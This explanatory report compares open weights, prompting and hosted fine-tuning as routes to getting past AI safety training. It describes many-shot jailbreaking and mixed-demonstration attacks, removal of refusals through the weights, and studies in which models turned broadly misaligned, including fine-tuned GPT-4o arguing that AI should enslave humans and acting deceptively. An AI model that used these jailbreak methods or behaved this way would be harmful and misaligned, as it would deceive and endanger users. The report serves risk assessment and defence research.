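# What open model weights enable beyond prompting and hosted fine-tuning

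## What a user can change with a prompt, a hosted fine-tuning service, and the weights

Open weights are the parameters of an artificial intelligence model that anyone may download and run on their own machines. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are language models with open weights. Other developers, including Anthropic, keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send text in and receive text back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

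Developers usually train chat models to decline harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can undo or bypass that training in ways that a customer of a hosted service can't. Customers can still get around it to some extent with carefully written prompts or, where the provider sells it, fine-tuning. The risk that open weights add depends on how much customers can already do with these methods. To compare the methods, it helps to know how a chat model produces a reply.

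### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first turns the whole conversation, including any instructions the provider placed at the top, into one sequence of tokens. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of that token's residual stream, which every layer of the model reads and adds to.

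Most of today's leading models are transformers, which are stacks of such layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. If *x*ₗ is the vector for one token as it enters layer *l*, then

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *u*ₗ

where *u*ₗ is the update that the layer computes from this vector and from those of the tokens before it. Because layers add, a later layer can still read what an earlier one wrote.

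The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its update. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every conversation. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text, so they change with every prompt.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

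p(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ / *T*), with the sum running over all tokens *u*.

The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A program samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model produces refusals in the same way. Safety training has adjusted the weights so that the tokens that begin a refusal become likely after a harmful request. A change to the prompt, the activations or the weights can turn the refusal into an answer if it shifts those probabilities back.

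Hosted products add software around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may include an inference-time filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts or replies while the model is in use. The filter is not part of the weights, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter as well.

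### Where each kind of access reaches

Prompting gives the user control of the tokens and little else. The prompt changes the activations, but the weights still determine how they are computed, and the provider's filters stay in place. The prompt alone can still change the model's behaviour, which is called in-context learning. Users often do this with demonstrations, which are worked examples that usually pair a request with the reply they want the model to imitate. A long prompt has room for hundreds of them. The effect lasts only while the demonstrations remain in the text the model is processing.

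In hosted fine-tuning, a provider trains a model further on a customer's data but keeps the weights. This training changes the layers' computations, so the new behaviour persists across conversations and takes up no room in the prompt. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* documents a service in which a training job produces a checkpoint, a saved state of the tuned model, with an identifier. The customer calls the tuned model by name, and the provider still runs it. The provider can inspect the training data before accepting the job.

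With open weights, the user runs every step of the computation. They can write any values into the residual stream between two layers, including values that no prompt could produce. They can also edit the weights directly, train on any data, store the weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), choose the sampling rule, and leave out the filter. Any change to a model's weights or activations that alters its safety behaviour counts as tampering. Whether this extra control leads to more harmful behaviour in practice than prompting does is an empirical question.

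Researchers who study audits rank access similarly. *Black-box* access means sending inputs and reading outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines *white-box* access as covering weights, activations, gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) and the ability to fine-tune, with many levels of access between the two. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), weight access is strictly stronger than access to the model's output probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute those probabilities. A weight holder can likewise send the model any prompt that a customer could.

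Several commercial and research arrangements fall between a hosted service and a download.

Some companies host open-weight models that others developed. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) describes how their customers can fine-tune only through the options the host exposes. Unlike other hosted customers, they can download the same model and use it outside the service, where the host's rules don't apply.

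Other companies run the training and then let the customer download the result. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells such a service. The customer writes the training loop and the company supplies the computing power. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the customer can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places fine-tuning services between prompting and open release because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The provider does not have these controls over copies of a tuned model that customers have downloaded.

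Structured access lets outsiders examine a model in depth without receiving its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces through which outside evaluators can use some grey- and white-box methods while the developer keeps the parameters. Developers can also give evaluators a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or with the refusals trained away. Evaluators can then see what the model does when it never declines, without needing the weights.

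| Kind of access | What the user can alter | What the provider can see | What the provider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | The prompt, including demonstrations; sometimes the sampling settings | Prompts and replies | It can block the account, tighten the filters, or replace the model for everyone |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The prompt, and the weights through training that the provider runs | Training data, prompts and replies | It can withdraw the tuned model and close the account |
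| Structured access for evaluators | Whatever the interface permits, sometimes including activations | Operations that pass through the interface | It can end the access, and no copy remains outside |
| Training service with download | The weights through training; everything after the download | The training run, but no later use elsewhere | It can refuse further training, but cannot recall the copy |
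| Open weights | Weights, activations, sampling, number format and filters | Nothing that happens on the user's own machine | Nothing in existing copies, though a download site can remove the files |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases for the last column. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

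A model can belong to different rows of the table at different times, or to several at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that Z.AI gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model before widening access and publishing the weights. At launch, users could download Thinking Machines' own model, Inkling, or fine-tune it on the company's service, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Researchers can use models like Inkling to compare kinds of access while holding the model constant.

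### Willingness and capability

The result of a harmful request depends on the model's willingness and capability. Willingness is whether the model complies or refuses, and researchers measure it with the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Capability is what the model can do once it complies. A model is fully willing but not very capable if it agrees to every request for attack code and writes code that never runs.

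Fewer refusals and greater ability are easy to confuse because many tests record only the final score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss before its release. On one set of long-form biology questions, the version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored higher than human experts. The paper attributes the gains across its biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to increased ability, but a single before-and-after score cannot separate the two. The test of debugging laboratory protocols is easier to interpret because the model seldom refused those questions even before the further training. On that test, the specially trained version still scored below the experts.

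Wallace and colleagues treat training a model not to refuse and training it to be skilled in a dangerous field as different threats. Their training against refusal brought the refusal rate close to zero and left general ability intact. The interventions that weight access permits can likewise be sorted by whether they change a model's willingness to answer or its ability. Removing the internal direction behind refusals changes willingness, as does much activation steering. Fine-tuning can change either. Leaving out a filter changes neither, but it lets through replies that the provider would have stopped.

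Prompts can also affect capability. Tse and colleagues point out that a model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material can still use such material when someone supplies it through a search tool. A fair comparison must therefore let the person prompting use documents and tools too.

### What counts as added risk

Added risk is the harm that weight access makes possible beyond what prompting or hosted fine-tuning already allows. For a given model, a given kind of harm and a given type of attacker:

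added risk = R(weights) − max[ R(best prompt), R(best hosted fine-tune) ]

R stands for expected harm, which nobody can measure directly, so researchers substitute test scores. The subtraction still shows which experiments would count as evidence. Researchers have to put serious effort into measuring both terms. If they compare an expertly modified model with the original given only a plain request, most of the difference may come from the weakness of the request.

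Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests when a user asks plainly, 80 when the user writes the best available prompt, and 95 after someone modifies the weights. The modification adds 90 answers compared with the plain request, but only 15 compared with the best prompt. If one answer in five is correct and usable by either route, the best prompt yields 16 usable answers and the modified weights yield 19. The 95 per cent compliance rate alone does not show whether modifying the weights made a small difference, as here, or a very large one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related correction by estimating a model's effective dangerous capability as its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects.

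Thinking Machines trained variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested their cyber skills and their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The variants were highly compliant but gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. These are the company's own results for models it describes as short of the frontier, and a stronger model might give a different result.

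The Inkling study also used a different baseline. Thinking Machines asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues call this *marginal risk*, the increase in risk to society from a release beyond that from existing models or other technologies. Marginal risk can be close to zero even when added risk is large. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, one more release changes little for society, but either model's weights may still let a user do far more than prompting would. Regulators deciding on a single release may care most about marginal risk, while added risk is relevant to the more general choice of whether to offer a model through a service or as a file.

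The gpt-oss study comes closer to a prompting baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified model with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The helpful-only version stood in for the most an attacker could get from o3 by clever prompting or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This is generous to prompting, since real attackers would meet some refusals. But o3 and gpt-oss are different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of access from the differences between them. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still do not measure open models against such baselines.

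The type of attacker matters because modifying a large model takes skill and hardware. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Open weights can still expand what ordinary users can do, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the modified model for others to download.

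Equal test scores would not prove that the added risk is zero either. A customer who spends a week trying to get harmful answers from a hosted model leaves those prompts on the provider's servers, and the provider may notice and close the account. Someone running a model on their own machine can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and no provider can interrupt them.

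## What demonstrations in a prompt can induce

Demonstrations make a good baseline for measuring added risk because researchers can count them and change their content while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. But another kind of prompt may work better on a given model, so a compliance rate obtained with demonstrations is a lower limit on what prompting can achieve.

### How the effect grows with the number of demonstrations

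In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful requests, then added a new harmful request at the end. (Jailbreaking means getting a model past its safety training.) Five demonstrations had no effect on their main test model, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 (released in 2023), but 256 worked consistently. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough to elicit harmful answers from all five models they tried, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

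The effect grew as a power law in the number of demonstrations, *n*:

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = *C n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

P is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply, and E averages over many requests. The left-hand side is large when the reply is unlikely and falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. *C* sets the curve's starting height, α sets how quickly the curve falls as demonstrations are added, and *K* is its lower limit, however many demonstrations are used.

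Suppose that for one request *C* = 16, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With 16 demonstrations, the left-hand side is 4, so the probability of the reply is e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent. The probability rises to about 14 per cent with 64 demonstrations and about 37 per cent with 256. If safety training doubles *C* and leaves α unchanged, an attacker can still reach the same probability by using four times as many demonstrations.

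Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made harmful replies less likely when the prompt held few demonstrations, but did not reduce α. They also found power laws on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism that lets a model learn a useful task from examples. If so, developers may struggle to remove the harmful effect without weakening the useful one. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from demonstrations, so they needed fewer.

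Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that training a model to refuse many-shot jailbreaking prompts only delayed the jailbreak. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61 per cent to 2 per cent.

All of those models are now out of date. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and again found a power law. They then tried to weaken it by stripping role markers from the user's text, both alone and together with fine-tuning. Chat software uses these markers to show whether the user or the assistant wrote each message. If a host strips them from a customer's text, an attacker has to invent substitutes, which the model may not recognise. The fine-tuning used about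 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in an appropriate reply.

Two other language models judged whether the replies were appropriate. The table gives results for the longest prompts that fit, which held 48 demonstrations on three of the four test sets and 28 on the fourth. The ranges cover the test sets and both judges.

| Share of replies judged appropriate | Original model | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
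|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of harmful requests | 54–79% | 99–100% | 96–99% | 97–100% |
| Questions with insulting replies as demonstrations | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original. Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved. Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference comes from their training examples, some of which contained invented markers.

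The result may not hold for longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery ran Llama-3.1-8B with a context window of only 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful requests, the curve still sloped downwards after fine-tuning, and they estimated that the model would start giving harmful answers at about 256 demonstrations. A prompt with that many demonstrations would be about four times as long as the context window.

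Only a host can strip the markers, so someone who runs an open-weight model can skip that defence. Fine-tuning stays in the weights wherever the model runs, but Ackerman and Panickssery point out that anyone who holds the weights can undo it.

### Mixing harmful and benign demonstrations

A prompt full of harmful demonstrations could teach a model that the assistant answers everything, or that it answers harmful requests in particular. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by adding benign demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request. If *B* is the number of benign demonstrations and *H* the number of harmful ones, the probability P that the model complies with a new harmful request could depend on them in three ways:

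- Only the total matters, so P = f(*B* + *H*). Swapping a harmful demonstration for a benign one should then change nothing.
- Only the harmful demonstrations matter, so P = f(*H*). The model already helps with harmless requests, so seeing more of them tells it nothing new.
- Both numbers matter separately, so P = f(*B*, *H*). Benign demonstrations might make the model more cooperative in general, which Dai and Patel call amplification. They might also remind it of its usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant and so reduce compliance, which they call dilution.

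Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They ran each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random selections of demonstrations, for 2,808 trials per condition. A separate model classified each reply as a refusal or not, so the compliance rates measure the models' willingness to answer rather than their capability.

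To test whether only the total number of demonstrations matters, the researchers fixed it at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis for these three models at every total. With 64 demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than it did with none when a quarter were harmful, and 17.0 points more often when three-quarters were. Gemma shifted more, from complying with 22.4 per cent of requests without demonstrations to 51.1 per cent when a quarter of the 64 were harmful and 68.3 per cent when three-quarters were.

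GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate stayed low throughout, though the test still detected small differences between harmful shares at the larger totals. These differences disappeared when Dai and Patel switched to benign demonstrations that they had made by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar sentence structure. In the other three models, the harmful share still mattered with these rewrites, so differences in length or phrasing between harmful and benign demonstrations are unlikely to explain the main result.

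For the second test, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones. They fitted a logistic regression:

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = β₀ + β₁ log(*H* + 1) + β₂ log(*B* + 1)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the model complies. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of benign demonstrations, controlling for harmful ones. It is near zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, positive if benign ones increase compliance, and negative if they reduce it.

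The last column of the table converts β₂ into the factor by which the odds change when the number of benign demonstrations increases from 0 to 31 (assuming natural logarithms).

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
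| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Benign demonstrations roughly halved the odds of compliance in Gemma and Llama, even though most of them had nothing to do with safety. For a model that would otherwise comply half the time, this means compliance falls from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. In GPT-OSS-20B, benign demonstrations increased the odds of compliance by a small but statistically significant amount. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model against long runs of harmful demonstrations but not against mixtures. This is a guess, since they could not inspect the training.

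OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so the effect of each stage can be measured more directly. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example replies. After this stage β₂ was +0.092, so 31 benign demonstrations would raise the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 38 per cent. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of better and worse replies. β₂ was then −0.011, no longer distinguishable from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall and left β₂ almost unchanged. Preference training seems to have stopped general cooperativeness from extending to harmful requests, but the evidence comes from one family of models.

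In the three susceptible models, harmful demonstrations generally had the most effect when they came just before the final request. With 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, moving the harmful ones from the beginning to the end changed Gemma's compliance by about 35 percentage points, Llama's by 19 and OLMo's by 13.

Dai and Patel also gave every demonstrated reply the same opening phrase, to test whether models would copy the demonstrations' style without also becoming willing to comply. Llama often did, and when the phrase was neutral, it appeared in 86.9 per cent of Llama's refusals. When the phrase signalled agreement, Gemma used it in 52.1 per cent of its compliant replies but in only 0.1 per cent of its refusals. Copying the demonstrations' format is poor evidence that a model has also become willing to comply.

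These patterns fit Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, in which each demonstration is evidence about how the assistant behaves. One such account also covers activation steering.

A model that resists prompts can have a larger added risk, as GPT-OSS-20B illustrates. Its compliance stayed low through 128 demonstrations, so the prompting term in the calculation is small, at least for this kind of prompt. But Dai and Patel used a version of the same model with its refusals removed to write the compliant replies in their demonstrations. Changing the weights therefore produced answers that the original would be expected to refuse, though this doesn't establish how often the modified version complies. Better safety training can reduce what prompting achieves without much changing what someone with the weights can do.

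### Bad advice as an example and as a document

Demonstrations can also change how a model answers harmless questions. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is given bad examples from a narrow domain, either in training or in its prompt. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that in these models it can stay hidden until a prompt contains cues from the training data.

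Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether reading bad advice in a prompt is enough to cause the effect. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a closed Google model, eight harmful answers about money or extreme sports in two formats. In the demonstration version, each answer was the assistant's reply to a user's question, and the prompt ended where the assistant would reply next. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. The model then answered 64 questions on subjects from its values and wishes to quick ways to make money.

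Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent replies stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned, because discarding them could have inflated the misalignment rate.

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, which gave 640 replies per condition. With the financial advice, 30.6 per cent of replies were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6 per cent after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19.8 to 41.1). With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent, a gap of 31.6 points (95 per cent interval 22.0 to 41.6). Demonstrations produced more misaligned replies than documents in all ten sets for both subjects. If the framing made no difference, all ten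 gaps for a subject would have the same sign in about 2 of 1,024 experiments.

Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical risk, so the model might only have been giving more advice of the kind it had just read. Liu and colleagues removed every question close to finance, physical danger, medicine, crime or people in crisis. On the remaining 35, the rates were 28.6 per cent after finance demonstrations and 31.4 per cent after sports demonstrations, compared with 1.1 and 1.4 per cent after documents. Grouping similar questions, so that near-duplicates did not count several times, left gaps of 27.9 and 27.0 points. A new set of 35 questions, in four prompt layouts, gave larger gaps of 51 to 68 points, but Liu and colleagues drew those questions from tests designed to bring out bad traits.

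The two versions differed in several ways at once, since the demonstrations had a question-and-answer layout and the documents had a heading. Another experiment varied these features separately, using one set of financial answers and 128 replies per condition.

| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| As demonstrations | 37.5% |
| As documents, with or without a heading | 0.0% |
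| As questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| As questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| As a record of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| As the same record, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| As documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect unless the prompt also told the model to continue in the same way. When Liu and colleagues used safe answers that matched the harmful ones in length and subject, that instruction produced no misaligned replies, compared with 54.3 per cent in both subjects when the answers were harmful. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a prompt that presented it as behaviour to continue.

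A simpler explanation is that the model was following instructions to imitate bad behaviour, and Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern. This explanation is harder to apply to the plain demonstrations because they contained no explicit instruction, though a prompt made of examples and an empty space for the next reply comes close to one.

Two human annotators checked the model judge's scores by labelling 320 replies from the main experiment, 80 from each condition, without knowing which condition a reply came from. A third settled their six disagreements. For finance, they labelled 31.3 per cent of the demonstration replies and none of the document replies misaligned, compared with 27.5 and 0.0 per cent for the model judge. For sports, the figures were 26.3 and 1.3 per cent, compared with the model judge's 26.3 and 0.0, so the model judge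 slightly undercounted overall. In a second check of 80 replies from the other experiments, chosen to include difficult cases, one annotator confirmed all 14 replies that the model judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed.

Only some models showed the effect. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed gaps of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either condition, but these were small screening tests with 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent, so the tests could have missed an effect as large as Kimi's. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 demonstrations, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

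Models also differed in whether the apparent source of the harmful advice mattered. Liu and colleagues placed the advice either in earlier assistant messages or in the output of a software tool, then told the model to continue in the same way. Gemini gave misaligned replies in 45 to 52 per cent of cases with either source. Grok did so in 35.2 per cent of cases for finance and 19.0 per cent for sports when the advice was in assistant messages, but in less than 2 per cent when it was in tool outputs. The Grok difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so a larger study is needed to test it.

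Gemini gave misaligned replies less often when the prompt held many financial demonstrations: about 40 per cent of the time with two to eight, 9.4 per cent with 32 and 7.8 per cent with 64. It also refused more often in the longer prompts. The test used only one set of examples, so the number of demonstrations may not be the cause. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the 2024 power law describes every behaviour that demonstrations can induce.

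Liu and colleagues also searched GPT-OSS-20B's activations for a direction that corresponded to harmful content presented as behaviour to continue. They found one, but pushing the activations along it did not make the model misaligned. The direction was therefore correlated with the condition, but there was no evidence that it caused misalignment.

Reckless answers to harmless questions are of little use to someone who wants help with a crime. But the finding matters to the comparison because, at least in Gemini, a few examples in a prompt produced a change in character that researchers had earlier produced by changing the weights.

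### What demonstrations cannot do

Success with a style of demonstration on one model does not reliably predict success on another. When Dai and Patel added an agreeable opening phrase to the demonstrated replies, compliance rose by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but fell by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Researchers therefore need a separate prompting baseline for every model whose weights they assess. A low compliance rate with one style may mean only that the style does not suit that model.

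Demonstrations also take up space. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tried ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, far too long for most models at the start of 2023, when a typical one could read about 4,000. By April 2024 some models could read a million, so length is now more of an inconvenience than a barrier. The demonstrations still leave less room for any documents or code that the task requires, and the user has to supply them again in each new conversation. They may also have less effect as a long conversation continues, because their position mattered a lot in Dai and Patel's tests.

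On a hosted service, the provider receives the whole prompt, and a run of harmful demonstrations is hard to disguise. The provider can screen for it, strip false markers or add its own instructions. Liu and colleagues tested added instructions on Gemini, using a provider-style message telling the model to treat the supplied material as untrusted evidence. Misaligned replies fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to none out of 105 in each of four tests. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to get around the message, so the result shows only that a host can defeat known, fixed prompts. Providers can also restrict the form of the input. In 2024, according to Anil and colleagues, chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented dialogue history, so the basic method required a developer interface.

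None of these controls applies to someone who runs the model on their own hardware. The four models Dai and Patel tested all have open weights, so the reported compliance rates are for models without a provider's safeguards. A hosted copy of the same model with a good filter might answer fewer of the prompts. To estimate the added risk for hosted customers, researchers would have to run the prompting side of the comparison with the filter in place.

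The hardest limit on demonstrations is that they can show a model what kind of reply to give, but the facts in the reply have to come from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. Anil and colleagues give the example of someone who wants help with a biological weapon but can't write demonstrations on the subject because they don't know the answers. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations on a varied range of other subjects could still work, while those from one unrelated subject failed. The varied demonstrations make the model more willing to use what it knows, without adding to its knowledge.

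Writing hundreds of harmful replies by hand is also laborious. Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a helpful-only model and note that an open one would work. A published model without refusals can thus supply the replies for a prompt that attacks a hosted model, so prompting and weight access are not fully separate routes. Some of the harm that researchers would attribute to prompting might therefore also depend on open weights.

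A user who has the relevant documents can put them in the prompt. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from supplied material, distinguishes this from learning a pattern through examples. It treats the knowledge as new but holds that the model must already be able to reason with it. According to *From Context to Skills* (2026), language models have not yet mastered learning from complex material of this kind. So a prompt full of technical papers does not make a weak model competent in the field.

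*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models generalized better, on average, from new information in the prompt than from training on the same information. Training can use far more material than fits in a prompt, but when the material does fit, a user who can only write prompts may lose little by not fine-tuning.

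## What hosted fine-tuning adds, and what the provider keeps

Fine-tuning helps customers who have more examples than a prompt can hold, or who don't want to send the same examples with every request. But the provider runs the whole process and can stop it at several points.

### A hosted job, step by step

The customer first prepares a file of example conversations, each pairing a prompt with the reply the customer wants. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer then uploads the file, so the provider holds every example before training starts.

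Next the provider screens the training file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the newest model customers could train, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused it. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The screening may also reject harmless files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused a training file the customer considered clean, though nobody outside OpenAI can check such a claim.

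The provider then trains the model on its own machines. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the company uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices, the only parts that training changes. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000, or less than 1 per cent as many. The customer can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, but the provider controls the training program and could add protective measures to it.

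The provider tests the tuned model after training. OpenAI assesses each model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many replies fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category the model failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and records only whether the customer may deploy it. If a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model must also pass a safety evaluation before the customer can use it. These tests can give inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum post, a customer reported that a data set that had produced an acceptable model later produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

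A model that passes runs on the provider's computers. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes the result as a private copy in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), meaning that other customers can't use it, but AWS still holds the weights. The provider can filter prompts and replies as it does for any other model. OpenAI can block individual users, for example over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and can cut off all access for an organisation that repeatedly breaks its rules. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts down the tuned versions.

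### Which models customers can still train

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only the GPT-4.1 family, which came out in April 2025. Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants will stop working on 14 January 2027.

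Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, goes a little further. In May 2026 it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though only to customers it approves. In this kind of training, the customer supplies a way to grade replies instead of example answers. GPT-5 is no longer recent, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on its own service in December 2026.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the general release of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. That model is older than Google's Gemini 4 models. Google Cloud also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini models in preview. As of April 2026, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its Claude interface and told interested customers to ask their contact at the company. In 2024, AWS opened a Claude model to fine-tuning, but it was small even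 by that year's standards.

The best hosted model an attacker can fine-tune may be older or smaller than the best one they can prompt. Someone estimating added risk has to check which models a provider lets customers fine-tune at the time, because hosted fine-tuning doesn't enter the calculation for any other model.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning was found in GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, so the training ran on a hosted service. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked questions that had nothing to do with programming, the tuned model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

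Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the data set gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The model trained on that version did not become misaligned, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. One explanation is that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, and secretly sabotaging users implies bad ones. Another, described by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, is that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one field. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, and both could be.

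Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models. Kaczér and colleagues report that the effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B than in GPT-4o. Other researchers have since produced it reliably in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so a weak result in a small open model is poor evidence that a provider's larger model is safe to train.

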